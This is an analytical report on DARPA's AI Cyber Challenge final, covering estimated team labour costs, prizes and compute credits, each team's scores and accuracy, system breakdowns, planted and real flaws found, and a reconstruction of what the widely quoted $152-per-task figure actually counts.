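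Nobody gives the share of working time as a percentage. Kim says that his team had no time for publications for two years, a considerable sacrifice for academics. In lkmidas's *Two-year Recap* (2025), a core member of 42-b3yond-6ug recalls that the team "pretty much abandoned" hacking contests, coursework and even research projects. These accounts suggest that core members worked close to full time, but they don't show how many of the 46 people on Team Atlanta's list were core members.

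The rule against human help meant that teams had to do more testing. In the second practice round, Buttercup stopped permanently after 3 of 18 challenges because one component could not handle the length of a file name. Trail of Bits later repeated the round successfully. Atlantis's patching code skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, to avoid "repairing" test harnesses. Hours after submitting the final version, the team noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in front of project names, which would have made Atlantis skip every file and submit no patches. Kim told DARPA's podcast that the team woke its patching developers at 5 a.m. to fix the line. None of the projects in the final had such a name. A builder who could watch and restart their system would have noticed the missing patches on the first day and changed one line, so they could have done far less testing.

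### An estimate of the labour cost

The figures below are an original estimate, and no team has published a total to check them against. The sum is:

labour cost = people × months × share of time × monthly cost of one full-time person

The small team has 8 people and the large one has 46, matching the number of people on FuzzingBrain's and Team Atlanta's author lists. The base case assumes that everyone works half time for 21 months, which gives 84 person-months for the small team and 483 for the large one. It also assumes that a full-time person costs $10,000 a month including overheads, which is between the $5,000 assumed for a doctoral student and the $20,000 assumed for an experienced security engineer in the United States.

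| Assumption | Small team | Large team |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $0.84 million | $4.83 million |
| Only half the listed people did sustained work | $0.42 million | $2.42 million |
| Only the last 11 months count | $0.44 million | $2.53 million |
| Everyone worked full time | $1.68 million | $9.66 million |
| Everyone cost $5,000 a month | $0.42 million | $2.42 million |
| Everyone cost $20,000 a month | $1.68 million | $9.66 million |
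| Half the people, 11 months, $5,000 a month | $0.11 million | $0.63 million |
| All the people, full time, $20,000 a month | $3.36 million | $19.32 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of thirty, so the base case is only a rough estimate. The low extreme assumes four students working half time for less than a year, which is hard to reconcile with what the teams say about their devotion. The high extreme for the large team is equally doubtful, because it assumes that every supervisor and occasional contributor worked full time at American industry rates, when many of the 46 were students or worked in South Korea. About a million dollars seems reasonable for a small university team. The base case also describes eight students working full time at $5,000 a month, since that costs the same as half-time work at a $10,000 monthly rate.

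At the industry rate of $20,000 a month, Trail of Bits' nine people would have cost $1.98 million for 11 months of full-time work, close to the $2 million that each finalist received after the semifinal. This is only a rough check on the rate, and the match is partly luck, because the company has not said how much of their time went into Buttercup. Still, it suggests that the semifinal prize could support a professional team of that size for the final year.

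### Prizes, credits and other support

DARPA put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Seven small businesses received $1 million each in March 2024, seven finalists received $2 million each after the semifinal, and the top three teams in the final received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. These payments add up to DARPA's total, so it evidently includes the small-business awards, which paid for development before any team had won a prize. Trail of Bits and Team Atlanta each collected $6 million in all, although Team Atlanta's members Georgia Tech and Samsung were not eligible for the small-business award.

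Prize money is a poor measure of what a system cost to build. FuzzingBrain and Shellphish each received $2 million despite their very different sizes, and adding prizes to wages would count the same money twice wherever a team paid its staff out of its winnings. The small-business awards are more informative. Seven companies received $1 million each, but only three companies reached the final, so at least four of the seven probably did not. A million dollars evidently did not guarantee a competitive system, even for companies that DARPA had picked.

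The teams did not have to pay for most of their computing. DARPA reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per team, for developing the final systems. Those donations total $1.05 million, and the three companies and Microsoft had already given smaller amounts of credit for the semifinal. Kim and colleagues also list $100,000 of Azure computing per team, which brings each team's development allowance to $250,000. Three practice rounds had separate budgets of $30,000, $30,000 and $80,000. If these were in addition to the allowance, as Kim and colleagues imply, each team could use up to $390,000 of computing and models before the scored round. The scored round's $135,000 budget is part of the run cost.

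Those amounts are upper limits. Buttercup, for instance, used only about $1,000 of its $30,000 in the first practice round. But teams could pay for more model use for development, and some may have done so. If a small team used its full $390,000, computing would make up almost a third of its build cost in the base case, compared with about 7 per cent for a team of Atlanta's size. A small team that relies on models to write its code saves on wages but depends more on this allowance.

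Besides credits, the model companies' help included higher usage limits. Anthropic normally limits how much text a customer can send to its models per minute, and Kim and colleagues found even its higher standard limits too low for running many challenges at once. The organisers negotiated limits more than four times as high. A private builder with the same budget might have had to wait for answers or redesign the system around the standard limits.

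Employers and sponsors paid for some of the rest. Team Atlanta thanks Georgia Tech, its applied research institute, Samsung, KAIST and New York University for support but gives no amounts. Samsung presumably paid its engineers on the team throughout. Money committed after the final is not part of the original build cost. Team Atlanta gave $2 million of its prize to a Georgia Tech laboratory for research, scholarships and running Atlantis on open-source projects. Trail of Bits set aside a "pretty significant portion" of its $3 million to maintain Buttercup, and DARPA and ARPA-H offered $1.4 million for putting the systems to use.

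The public cost of running the competition remains unknown. ARPA-H joined in March 2024 and enlarged the prize pool, but DARPA's two results announcements list only prizes and credits, not spending on staff, contractors or events. The work involved more than 100 collaborating organisations, according to Zhang and colleagues. Kudu Dynamics prepared dozens of challenges, built the servers and ran three rehearsals before the scored round. DARPA also staged an exhibition at the 2024 semifinal that drew more than 12,500 visits.

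Test material is part of the cost of building a system. Teams learned from the practice rounds which parts of their systems broke, but they also needed tests of their own. Team Atlanta assembled a set of known flaws from the Cyber Grand Challenge and OSS-Fuzz before it built much else, and later ran its system against an internal test set every day. Trail of Bits had two people writing challenges. A private builder would have to pay for this work or use the challenges that the competition has since released.

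### What a private builder would pay

The teams' accounts come from the seven finalists. About 35 other teams also worked for months but lost in the semifinal, and someone who sets out to build a cyber reasoning system cannot know in advance whether it will be good enough. The time and money the finalists spent therefore understate what a typical attempt must risk. The organisers took the top seven entries however good the eighth was, so the semifinal results do not show that five in six attempts fail.

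The teams that lasted also have reasons to slant their accounts. Trail of Bits sells security services and wants people to adopt Buttercup, and Brown told DARPA's podcast that virtually any organisation could afford this kind of work. He was talking about using a finished system to find and patch flaws, so his claim is little guide to the cost of building one. Academics may remember two hard years as harder than they were. Still, Zhang and colleagues mention the risk of burnout and the strain of changing rules, which wage estimates leave out.

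A university system looks cheap because students accept low pay in return for a degree and research they can publish, both of which the competition delayed. At the higher rate in the table, a company would pay experienced engineers $1.68 million for the same 84 person-months. They might work faster and need fewer months, but we can't test that from the accounts.

Existing software also lowers the cost of building these systems. Fuzzers, code-search tools and the OSS-Fuzz build scripts took other people many years to develop, and every team used some of them for free. Most are open source, so a new team would save the same money, but it would lack the experience of people who had spent a decade working on such tools. Free software also often needed more work than its reputation suggested. Team Atlanta had hoped to use existing concolic execution programs unmodified, but found that even the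 best needed substantial engineering before they could handle large projects.

A private builder could leave out whatever served only the competition, such as the scoring strategy and the organisers' logging. Trail of Bits took one month to detach Buttercup from the competition's infrastructure and make a version that runs on a laptop, which suggests that the competition-specific parts are fairly easy to remove. Someone who wanted only to find flaws could also save on patching. Team Atlanta's base estimate falls from $4.83 million to $1.76 million if it excludes the 14 of the team's 46 authors who worked on patching and counts only the last 11 months. The same calculation for a team as small as FuzzingBrain would give a few hundred thousand dollars. These figures exclude harnesses and working builds, which the organisers supplied. They also exclude exploits, which an attacker would need but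 which the teams' accounts give no basis for pricing.

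## The scored final: what was found, patched and missed

The final's 48 scored challenges arrived in seven phases, and within each phase the systems worked on several challenges at once. The 63 planted vulnerabilities were spread unevenly across the 24 projects. Seven projects had none, so a system could score there only by finding a zero-day. Four others had 34 of the 63: Wireshark, which analyses network traffic (12), the PDF library PDFBox (9), POI, which reads Microsoft Office files (7), and the download tool curl (6). At least three teams lost a good share of the available points because their systems broke down on one of these four.

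Together, the seven teams found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA says they submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average. It doesn't say what starting point it measured from, and the average leaves out every flaw that no team patched.

### Why the percentages differ

The slides Carney showed at the announcement gave these results as 77 and 61 per cent, based on the original total of 70 planted vulnerabilities. With the corrected total of 63, DARPA gives 86 and 68 per cent. The 77 per cent figure still appears elsewhere, for example on a page by the ACTION AI Institute, whose research Shellphish built on. DARPA's corrected page also wrongly describes 68 per cent as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 patched vulnerabilities are 68 per cent of the 63 planted and 80 per cent of the 54 that teams identified.

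The 54 planted flaws are those found by at least one of the seven systems, so the figure does not measure any single system's performance. Kim and colleagues credit Atlantis, the most successful system, with 43 of 70, or 61 per cent. That fraction uses the old total, and its numerator seems to include zero-days as well as planted flaws, because the same list credits FuzzingBrain with 28 finds, six of which were zero-days according to Sheng and colleagues. Excluding those six leaves FuzzingBrain with 22 planted flaws, or 35 per cent of 63. Team Atlanta says that Atlantis found six of the real flaws announced in August 2025. Subtracting these leaves Atlantis with about 37 planted flaws, or 59 per cent.

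Someone who ran only Atlantis, the winning system, under the same conditions could therefore expect to find about six in ten of the planted flaws, rather than the headline figure of nearly nine in ten. Atlantis produced 31 correct patches, so it repaired at most half of the planted flaws. The systems' findings also overlapped less than one might expect. The seven teams submitted 203 valid PoVs for 72 distinct flaws on the August 2025 count, so each flaw was found by fewer than three teams on average.

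### Comparison with the semifinal

In the semifinal a year earlier, about 40 teams together found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities (37 per cent) and patched 15 (25 per cent), taking two hours per patch on average. The share found had more than doubled by the final. Repair improved less than the headline figures imply, with teams patching 68 per cent of the vulnerabilities they found in the semifinal and 80 per cent in the final.

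The rise doesn't show how much the technology improved, because almost everything else changed too. As lkmidas remembers it, the semifinal systems ran once, on a single day, and had four hours for each of five whole codebases. Their budgets were hundreds of times smaller than in the final, and they had no practice rounds beforehand. In the final, two thirds of the challenges pointed to a particular code change. The semifinal also required a PoV before every patch, which kept its patch count down.

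The semifinal's total, however, combined the results of far more systems, which should have raised it, although many of them were weak. The semifinal also included the Linux kernel. According to lkmidas, an early version of BugBuster was the only system to find a flaw there, so Team Atlanta's impression that no system worked on the kernel was not quite right. On one or two other codebases, BugBuster produced nothing because the build failed in ways its team had never tested. The team concluded that it needed far more testing and adopted the motto "Keep It Simple & Stable".

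### Scores and accuracy

The table combines the official scores and submission counts from Zhang and colleagues with the counts of correct results from Kim and colleagues. It leaves out duplicate submissions. The last column gives the points each team lost to the accuracy factor.

| Team | Score | Valid PoVs | Correct patches | Patch accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | 84% | 0.4 |
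| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | 79% | 0.6 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | 32% | 16.3 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | 23% | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1.1 |

Team Atlanta won by nearly 80 per cent, and most of its lead came from repair. It earned 171 points for patches and 136 for bundles, but only 80 for PoVs.

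The accuracy factor was lenient, but it still dropped Theori below Trail of Bits. Before the deduction, Theori had 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. Theori finished 8.7 points behind, which halved its prize. On its blog, Team Atlanta used Theori's overall share of correct submissions to calculate a factor of 0.90, which implies a 10 per cent loss. The actual loss was about 7 per cent, because the rules applied the factor to each challenge separately and Theori's errors were concentrated in a few of them.

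FuzzingBrain's errors clustered too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. This is plausible for FuzzingBrain, which allowed up to five patches per vulnerability and told vulnerabilities apart mainly by where the program crashed. One flaw that crashed in several places could therefore produce many patches. Theori's willingness to patch without a PoV also helped it, as three of its correct patches had none. Team Atlanta had built the same ability into Atlantis but decided, after long debate and internal tests, not to use it.

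Shellphish's perfect record covers only 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws it happened to patch. The larger sample from Atlantis, the best system, is a better guide to what a user would face. Atlantis submitted patches that had passed its own checks for 42 flaws, and the organisers gave points for 31 of them after inspecting the code by hand. They did not disclose why they rejected the others. Some were probably duplicates, since only 37 patches counted. Six of those 37 were wrong, so if a maintainer had merged everything from Atlantis, about one patch in six would have been bad.

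The teams did poorly on SARIF reports. Eight of the 13 reports were valid, so a program that answered "correct" every time would have been right eight times. BugBuster did best with ten right answers, followed by Artiphishell with nine. Atlantis answered only when it had a matching PoV, yet it accepted two of the five false reports. The teams did much better on bundles, getting 91 of 99 right. Seven of the eight failures came from a bad patch in the bundle rather than a wrong link.

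The table's ranking is wrong for someone who wants only to find flaws, not repair them. On PoV points alone, Atlantis still leads with 79.6, but BugBuster moves from sixth place to second with 70.1, and the next four teams have between 47.8 and 54.3. FuzzingBrain's small team earned 66 per cent of Atlantis's PoV points, compared with 39 per cent of its total score. The extra labour behind the largest system improved patching and bundling much more than discovery.

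### Real flaws in the same code

The systems also found flaws that the organisers had not planted, and three different counts are in circulation.

| Source | Found | Patched | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carney's slides, August 2025 | 18 | 11 | Real flaws known at the announcement |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 25 | 12 | Distinct real vulnerabilities in 10 projects |
| Woeste, after disclosure work | 27 | – | Candidate issues that outside engineers reproduced |

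Of the 18 flaws that Carney announced, 6 were in C and 12 in Java. Developers of systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, had independently found and patched one of the C flaws. All 11 patches were for Java. According to the slides, more information would follow once the organisers had finished reporting the flaws to maintainers.

The higher count, 27, comes from *Hack to the Future* by Woeste, who works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, the non-profit that managed those reports. She writes that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates over several rounds of testing. None of the three sources explains how its number relates to the others. The count most likely grew as people analysed the crashes after the event, and the difference between 25 and 27 may depend on whether two crashes with a shared cause are treated as one vulnerability or two issues.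 For most purposes, the best figures to quote are 25 found and 12 patched, because they are based on the competition's full database and refer to distinct flaws.

Not all of the reproducible findings were security problems. POI's developers, for instance, warn users to expect any kind of error when the library processes a document, so an input that merely causes an error is not a vulnerability by their standards. Some projects had already fixed the code by the time Ada Logics tested it, and OSS-Fuzz had already reported one flaw that its project had not fixed. Woeste does not say how many findings remained after these exclusions.

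Still, all seven teams found at least one real flaw, often in code that had already been fuzzed for years. Teams repaired 80 per cent as many planted flaws as they found, but for real flaws the figure was only 48 per cent. Planted flaws may be easier to repair, since a person inserted them in one place and knew what the correct code looked like.

There is no discovery rate for real flaws, because nobody knows how many the 24 projects contained.

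### What stopped the systems

At least six of the seven systems suffered a serious technical failure. The most consequential may have been running out of disk space. Wireshark has 4.9 million lines of code and 47 harnesses, each of which compiles into about 20.9 gigabytes, so a full build needs about a terabyte. One Wireshark challenge arrived in the third phase. Buttercup, which had been competitive until then, scored almost nothing after that phase, and RoboDuck stalled one phase later. Zhang and colleagues think the build filled both systems' disks. They also found that RoboDuck was still sending requests to language models about challenges from the first phase, which suggests it had not cleaned up after finished work.

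Buttercup had broken down early in the second practice round. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* says it had performed better than any other system in the first.

Wireshark accounted for a large part of Atlantis's success. Kim and colleagues list 42 flaws that Atlantis's patching agents worked on. Of these, 14 are in Wireshark, and each has at least one patch that passed the automatic checks. But Atlantis also lost points because the project is so large. The system allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and in one Wireshark challenge the build used up most of that time.

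Lacrosse failed because its main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, according to the team's post-mortem. lkmidas describes a design in which a central computer assigns all the work and the other computers communicate only with it. When it failed, the others stopped receiving work. Before the crash, Lacrosse had generated more than 1,200 PoVs, all for a single flaw.

BugBuster kept running but lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted patches. It had valid PoVs for 41 flaws, two fewer than Atlantis, and correct patches for three. lkmidas, writing before the results were out, says the team added two patch-handling components shortly before the deadline, after the organisers had settled the rules on duplicates. He calls testing them "a nightmare". He doesn't connect them to the bug, which nobody had found yet, but late and poorly tested submission code is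 an obvious possible cause.

BugBuster's few successful patches earned about 7.5 points each, including their bundles. If it had correctly patched 20 of the 41 flaws it found, about the same proportion as FuzzingBrain, it would have scored roughly 230 points in total and finished second with plain fuzzing and a single patching agent.

Artiphishell had several faults, including a wrong setting for its language-model budget, and used less than 6 per cent of its allowance for models, so part of this very broad system may have barely run.

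Atlantis, the winning system, also failed silently. On both POI challenges it did nothing except send the regular signal that told the organisers it was still running. It therefore had no chance at the 7 planted flaws, out of 63, that those challenges contained.

FuzzingBrain is the exception. Zhang and colleagues report no comparable breakdown for it, and its plain structure probably left less to go wrong.

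### Flaws that slipped through small gaps

Other losses came from mismatches so small that a system could run perfectly and still miss the flaw. Each of these concerns a vulnerability that ordinary fuzzing can find:

- The video decoder dav1d contained a calculation whose result was too large for its variable. The usual sanitizer, which watches memory accesses, ignores this kind of error, and a different one detects it. Several teams had included the right sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.
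- One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run with the same input. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times by default. Systems that checked a PoV by running it once threw away valid ones.
- The networking tool shadowsocks had five buffer overflows in one long function, a few lines apart. Systems that grouped crashes by function took them for a single flaw and so missed the points for the others.
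- PDFBox came with its own copy of the Java fuzzer Jazzer, which replaced the modified copies that teams had installed. The image library libavif started its fuzzer in a non-standard way, and some systems failed to start on it at all.

Three systems patched overflows in shadowsocks that they had never proved, because a model looking at one overflow found the same mistake elsewhere in the function and corrected every instance. Two of those systems had no feature for patching unproved flaws.

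An experienced fuzzing engineer would know to guard against such gaps, but that knowledge doesn't appear in a budget as a separate item.

### Flaws that defeated everyone

Nine of the planted flaws went undetected. Two of these were in curl and required an input that had gone through several steps of encryption or scrambling. One combined the AES cipher with Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A language model makes small errors when it works through such steps without tools, and one wrong byte spoils the input. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the model tools to check each step.

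A single PDFBox harness led to six planted flaws that made the program hang or exhaust its memory. Error reports for hangs look much the same whatever the cause, so the systems merged separate flaws into one. Once the fuzzer had found an easy hang, it kept hitting that hang and never reached the code behind it. A human tester would temporarily fix the first hang and carry on, but none of the seven systems did that.

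Patching failed on similar flaws. General coding agents that researchers tried later also failed to repair seven Java flaws among the 20 planted flaws that no team repaired. Four of the seven were infinite loops. Patching agents start from the list of functions that were active when the program crashed, so they have little to work with when a program hangs instead. Another of the seven was a search pattern that takes extremely long to run on certain texts. To repair it, an agent has to work out which texts take longest.

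### How much of the gap stability explains

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the difference in scores, and the timing of the points supports them. Atlantis built most of its lead from the third phase on, when several rivals had stopped or slowed down. The organisers had not sorted the challenges into phases by difficulty or type, so if better techniques were the main reason for the lead, it should have grown more evenly.

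But the later phases also contained most of the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd. The organisers had made many of these easy to find, to test patching and the handling of duplicates. A system that was good at patching would have outscored its rivals in those phases even if they had all kept working. Both explanations fit the scores, and both may be true.

The evidence is also uneven. The Lacrosse, BugBuster and Artiphishell teams each named a specific fault in their own post-mortems. A team has some reason to blame a crash rather than a weak design, but BugBuster's 41 finds and 3 patches are hard to explain any other way. For Buttercup and RoboDuck, which matter most to the argument because they finished second and third, the full disk is inferred from partial logs that teams uploaded. The winner, Team Atlanta, cannot tell which of its agents wrote five of its patches because its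 logs are cut off.

The Team Atlanta members behind the analysis could be biased in either direction, because blaming crashes for the low scores makes both their rivals' techniques and their own engineering look better. Several teams did lose many points to technical failures, but attributing "most of the gap" to them is a judgement, since nobody has calculated what each team would have scored without them.

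The cost of building such a system depends heavily on why the others scored lower than Atlantis. If their techniques were weaker, matching Atlantis would take a comparable research group. If the trouble was a full disk or a wrong setting, an operator could have logged in and fixed much of it within hours. The final's rules barred operators from logging in, so its scores probably understate what the cheaper systems can do with a person watching over them.

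### What the final could not test

Each system ran the scored round once. Language models and fuzzers both depend on chance, so a second run would have produced somewhat different scores. Team Atlanta's lead was large enough that it would very likely have finished first again, but Trail of Bits and Theori, separated by 8.7 points, might have swapped places.

The planted flaws are also an uncertain guide to real ones. In *AIxCC curl details*, on daniel.haxx.se, the maintainer of curl calls the six in his project "rather straight forward". The organisers had added invented features to curl, including a protocol named "totallyfineprotocl" (sic), and put crude mistakes into the new code. One mistake copied a line of a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. He suspected that many current tools would find such flaws, and thought that altered versions of curl's own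 past mistakes would have been more realistic. However, he had seen only part of the code, and two of the six were the encrypted ones that defeated every team. A faulty line can be obvious to a reader even when the input that reaches it is very hard to construct. Some planted flaws in other projects were artificial in ways that made them easier. Zhang and colleagues mention back doors marked with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest, which a patching agent only had to delete.

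The organisers supplied the harnesses and build scripts, and 42-b3yond-6ug's experience suggests how much work that saved. To test BugBuster, the team collected more than 200 known flaws in over 80 projects that were already part of OSS-Fuzz, but only about 80 flaws in 40 projects were usable. Some projects would not build with the competition's version of the tools, some could not use a local copy of the source code, and others were listed as C but written in C++. Software outside OSS-Fuzz would presumably have been even harder to prepare.

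All the scored code was in C or Java. DARPA reports similar success rates in the two languages, but the results don't show how well the systems would handle the JavaScript, Python or PHP behind most websites.

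## The spending record: what a run cost and what the 152-dollar figure counts

The organisers recorded what each system spent in the scored round, when every team could spend up to $85,000 on Azure computing and $50,000 on model fees. Carney put the total for all seven teams at $359,000. The breakdown below comes from Kim and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same numbers.

| Team | Azure computing | Model fees | Total | Share of the $135,000 limit |
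|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 77% |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 29% |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 24% |
| FuzzingBrain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 56% |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 43% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 29% |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $700 | $7,800 | 6% |

The rows add up to about $355,500, $3,500 less than Carney's total. Nearly all of the gap is in model fees, where his slides give $82,000 and the rows add up to $78,900. Nobody has explained the gap, but a one per cent difference hardly affects what follows.

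Computing took about 77 per cent of the money, mostly because fuzzers need many processors. Team Atlanta planned to give each full scan about 1,500 processor cores for twelve hours and each delta scan about 3,000 cores for six. Both come to 18,000 core-hours per challenge, which would take a 16-core desktop computer 47 days. The team also set aside a fifth of its Azure budget for overheads such as storage, networking and monitoring. BugBuster, the 42-b3yond-6ug system that relies on fuzzers, spent 97 per cent of its money on computing. Trail of Bits was the only team that spent more on models than on computing.

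The systems together sent about two million queries to models, at roughly four cents each. Trail of Bits sent 12.8 billion tokens (the word fragments suppliers use to measure text), three times as many as Team Atlanta, but paid $8,300 less because it used cheaper models and got shorter answers. Suppliers charge more for output than for input.

Team Atlanta spent $20,000 of its $29,400 bill on Anthropic's models, although Carney's slides list three OpenAI models as the ones the team used most. Across all seven teams, Anthropic's models accounted for about 70 per cent of the fees.

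### Why so much money was left over

No team used up its allowance, and together they spent 38 per cent of the $945,000 available. They spent less than a quarter of the portion set aside for models. Even Team Atlanta, which required its system, Atlantis, to be designed to use the full budget, left $31,700 unspent. The team had divided its model budget among suppliers in advance, and Atlantis used nearly all of the $21,900 planned for Anthropic but only about a third of each of the amounts planned for OpenAI ($20,100) and Google ($7,900).

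Several systems broke down during the round, so a low bill doesn't necessarily mean a system was efficient. Nobody has published hourly spending, so we can't tell whether teams kept paying for idle machines after their systems stalled. If they did, a run of Buttercup or RoboDuck without breakdowns would cost more in total but less per flaw than its run in the final.

Kim and colleagues see a clear correlation between spending and performance. For total spending, the correlation depends on the teams at the top and bottom of the table. FuzzingBrain and Shellphish spent far more than Trail of Bits and Theori but scored lower. Model fees follow the ranking much more closely. Only Theori and FuzzingBrain are out of order, and they spent almost the same amount on models. Trail of Bits concluded that models were "money well-spent".

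Higher model fees could also be a result of better performance. A system that finds more flaws has more patches to write, which raises its fees, while a system that crashes stops adding to them. BugBuster found 41 flaws, almost as many as Atlantis, on $1,100 of model fees. It was weak at submitting patches, which earned more points than any other kind of submission. The link between model fees and score is therefore little evidence of what it takes to find flaws.

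### The practice rounds

The $359,000 covers only the scored round, and the three practice rounds before it had their own budgets. The table's row for the final includes both the 48 scored challenges and the five unscored ones.

| Round (2025) | Azure limit | Model limit | Challenges | Limit per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice 1, April | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $15,000 |
| Practice 2, May | $20,000 | $10,000 | 15 | $2,000 |
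| Practice 3, June | $50,000 | $30,000 | 30 | $2,700 |
| Final, from 26 June | $85,000 | $50,000 | 53 | $2,500 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the final's budgets came to "hundreds of dollars per challenge". The limit was higher, but most teams did spend hundreds of dollars per challenge. Average spending per team was about $970 per challenge, ranging from $150 for Lacrosse to $1,950 for Team Atlanta.

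The seven teams could have spent up to $980,000 in the practice rounds, slightly more than in the final. How much they actually spent is largely unknown, but it counts as part of the cost of building the systems.

### The 152-dollar figure

DARPA's average of about $152 is the best-known number from the competition, but its meaning shifted as people repeated it. Carney's slides give it as the cost per "task success", meaning a PoV, a patch, a SARIF assessment or a bundle. Kathleen Fisher, who directs the DARPA office behind the competition, also spoke of a "successful task" on DARPA's podcast. DARPA's results page and Axios gave the figure per "competition task", without the word "success". Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) kept the original sense, but Infosecurity Magazine printed the heading "$152 Per Fix", and the ACTION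 AI Institute described $152 as the average cost of identifying and patching a vulnerability.

Those last two versions are wrong even if DARPA's arithmetic is right, because a flaw that a system has proved, patched and bundled counts as three successes, which would cost $456 at DARPA's rate. A correct SARIF assessment would bring the total to four successes and $608.

The arithmetic is itself hard to reproduce. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. The submission counts from Zhang and colleagues imply far fewer once duplicates are left out:

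- 203 valid PoVs
- 99 correct patches
- about 38 correct SARIF assessments
- 91 correct bundles

That makes about 431 successes, at roughly $830 each. Treating every submission that counted towards accuracy as a success, whether it was right or wrong, would raise the total to only about 600, at $600 each.

Later corrections can't explain the gap, because the organisers already had the lower counts in August 2025. Carney's slides list 89.33 per cent of Trail of Bits' submissions as correct, which matches 67 out of 75, the totals that Zhang and colleagues published for the team six months later.

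DARPA has not explained its method on the slides, on the results page or in the podcast. It may have counted duplicates. The rules treated a second working PoV for the same flaw as neither right nor wrong, so a simple count of PoVs that reproduced a crash would include it. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. Adding those to the 431 leaves about 730 successes unexplained, or some 120 for each of the other six teams. That is plausible, because Atlantis's logs contain 118 PoVs that passed the automatic check and another 151 marked as duplicates, although the team got credit for only 43 distinct flaws. Carney's slides offer another small hint, an award to Lacrosse for a PoV success rate above 95 per cent. Such a rate makes more sense if all 1,200 PoVs were counted than if only one was.

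If this conjecture is right, the other six teams paid about $300 per success, and a single malfunctioning system halved the published figure.

DARPA may instead have divided only the model fees. At $152 each, $82,000 would pay for about 540 successes, which is closer to 431 but matches no published count. Nothing on the slide indicates that the figure leaves out computing, either. Without a method from DARPA, $830 per correct and distinct submission is the safer figure to quote.

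### What one flaw or one patch cost

Even the $830 figure isn't much use to somebody planning to run such a system, because it averages together yes-or-no verdicts on warnings and working repairs. The next table divides each team's total cost by a single kind of result. The flaws it counts include both real and planted ones.

| Team | Per flaw proved | Per correct patch | Per point |
|---|---|---|---|
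| Team Atlanta | $2,400 | $3,330 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $1,410 | $2,080 | $181 |
| Theori | $940 | $1,590 | $151 |
| FuzzingBrain | $2,690 | $5,390 | $490 |
| Shellphish | $2,060 | $5,250 | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $970 | $13,270 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $7,800 | $810 |

The costs per point come from Trail of Bits, except the one for Lacrosse. The company's table gives $751 for Lacrosse, but that figure is based on a total smaller than the sum of the table's two entries for the team. Cost per point is useful only for comparing competitors under these rules. Theori's $151 is unrelated to DARPA's $152.

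Someone choosing one system to run would look at the cost per flaw or per patch. Theori was cheapest on both, which fits the "Thrifty" award it received for spending the least per vulnerability patched. BugBuster cost nearly as little per flaw and found more flaws. Team Atlanta spent $63,500 more than BugBuster's team and proved only two more flaws, but it also produced 28 more correct patches.

A sponsor who paid for all seven systems and pooled their results would have spent about $6,650 for each of the 54 distinct planted flaws found, or $8,350 for each of the 43 that at least one team patched. These figures are higher than most individual teams' costs because the sponsor pays several times for a flaw that several systems find, but the pooled results include flaws that the best single system missed.

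Neither figure measures the cost per real flaw. The teams found 25 real flaws, so total spending works out to about $14,400 each. This overstates the cost because the same money also went toward the planted flaws, although someone scanning ordinary software would have only real flaws to spread the cost over. Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaws, and spending on those eight would give a fairer estimate, but nobody has published it.

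### What repair added to the bill

The costs per flaw and per patch in the table can't be added together, because each is calculated from total spending. Team Atlanta's plans allow a rough split between finding and patching. The team reserved about a quarter of its model budget for patching. It also gave its patching agents five 32-core machines per challenge, or 160 of the 1,500 to 3,000 cores it planned to use. If actual spending followed these plans, patching accounted for $11,000 to $15,000 of the $103,300, or about $360 to $490 per correct patch.

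Repair was therefore cheap once Atlantis had found the flaw. Leaving repair out would have saved only 11 to 15 per cent of the run cost, but a larger share of the labour.

The bill also leaves out the time spent checking patches. RoboDuck submitted 63 patches that counted, 20 of them correct, so a maintainer would have had to read about three for each good one. Buttercup submitted 24, with 19 correct. If a reviewer costs $125 an hour, based on the $20,000 a month assumed earlier for an experienced engineer, and each review takes an hour, RoboDuck's correct patches cost $1,980 each in total and Buttercup's cost $2,240. If a review takes more than about two hours, Buttercup is cheaper per correct patch.

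### The comparison with bug bounties

DARPA claims on its results page that the systems produced bug reports and patches "for a fraction of the cost of traditional methods". For comparison, it says that bug bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) explains that in a bounty programme, security experts search a company's systems for vulnerabilities and report them. The company pays for the reports it accepts.

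Bounties are a hunter's income, so they must cover the time spent searching, checking that a flaw matters and writing the report, as well as any weeks that turned up nothing. The $152 figure covers only part of the cost of the competition systems. It includes their failed attempts during the scored round, because DARPA divided spending by the number of successes. But it leaves out the builders' wages, the practice rounds, the components that the teams built and then dropped, and the harnesses and working builds that the organisers supplied.

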